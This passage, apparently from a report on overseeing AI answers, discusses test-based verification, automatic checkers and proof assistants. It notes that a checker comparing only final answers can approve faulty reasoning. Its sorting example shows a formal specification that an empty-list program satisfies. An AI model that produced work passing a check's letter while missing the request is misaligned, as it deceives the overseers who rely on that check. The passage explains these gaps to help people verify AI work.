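However, if human mistakes cause a right answer to fail each test 2% of the time, it will pass all five only about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). Adding tests lowers the risk of accepting a wrong answer but raises the risk of rejecting a right one. The method also requires knowing how likely each test is to expose a false claim. This is sometimes possible for mathematics and scheduling problems, but usually not for a legal opinion or a diagnosis.

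### Replacing the human label

Where a program can check the whole answer, it makes sense to use it instead of a rater. Kenton and colleagues' automatic answer-checker outperformed both of their methods that used an AI judge. But it compared only final answers, so it could approve a solution that reached the right number by faulty reasoning. For claims about the world, a system such as SAFE can replace the person who searches for evidence, but its verdict can be wrong if it finds poor sources or misreads them.

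Proof assistants are programs that check the reasoning itself. They accept a mathematical proof only if every step follows from stated definitions and rules, so nobody has to find the argument convincing. This becomes more useful as models solve problems whose solutions few people could judge by reading them. Liu and colleagues mention one such solution, published by OpenAI in September 2026, to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids.

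People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches their request, because, as Zhang and colleagues note, a theorem written for a proof assistant may not match the original claim. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list, along with a proof that it works. The formal statement might require the output to be in order but not require it to contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy this statement, and the proof assistant would correctly accept the proof.

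A non-expert could understand that mistake once someone pointed it out, but might not notice it alone, since raters often miss omissions. In advanced mathematics, even reading the statement can require specialist knowledge of the definitions. Still, the statement is usually much shorter than the proof, and its meaning doesn't depend on how persuasively a model argues for it.
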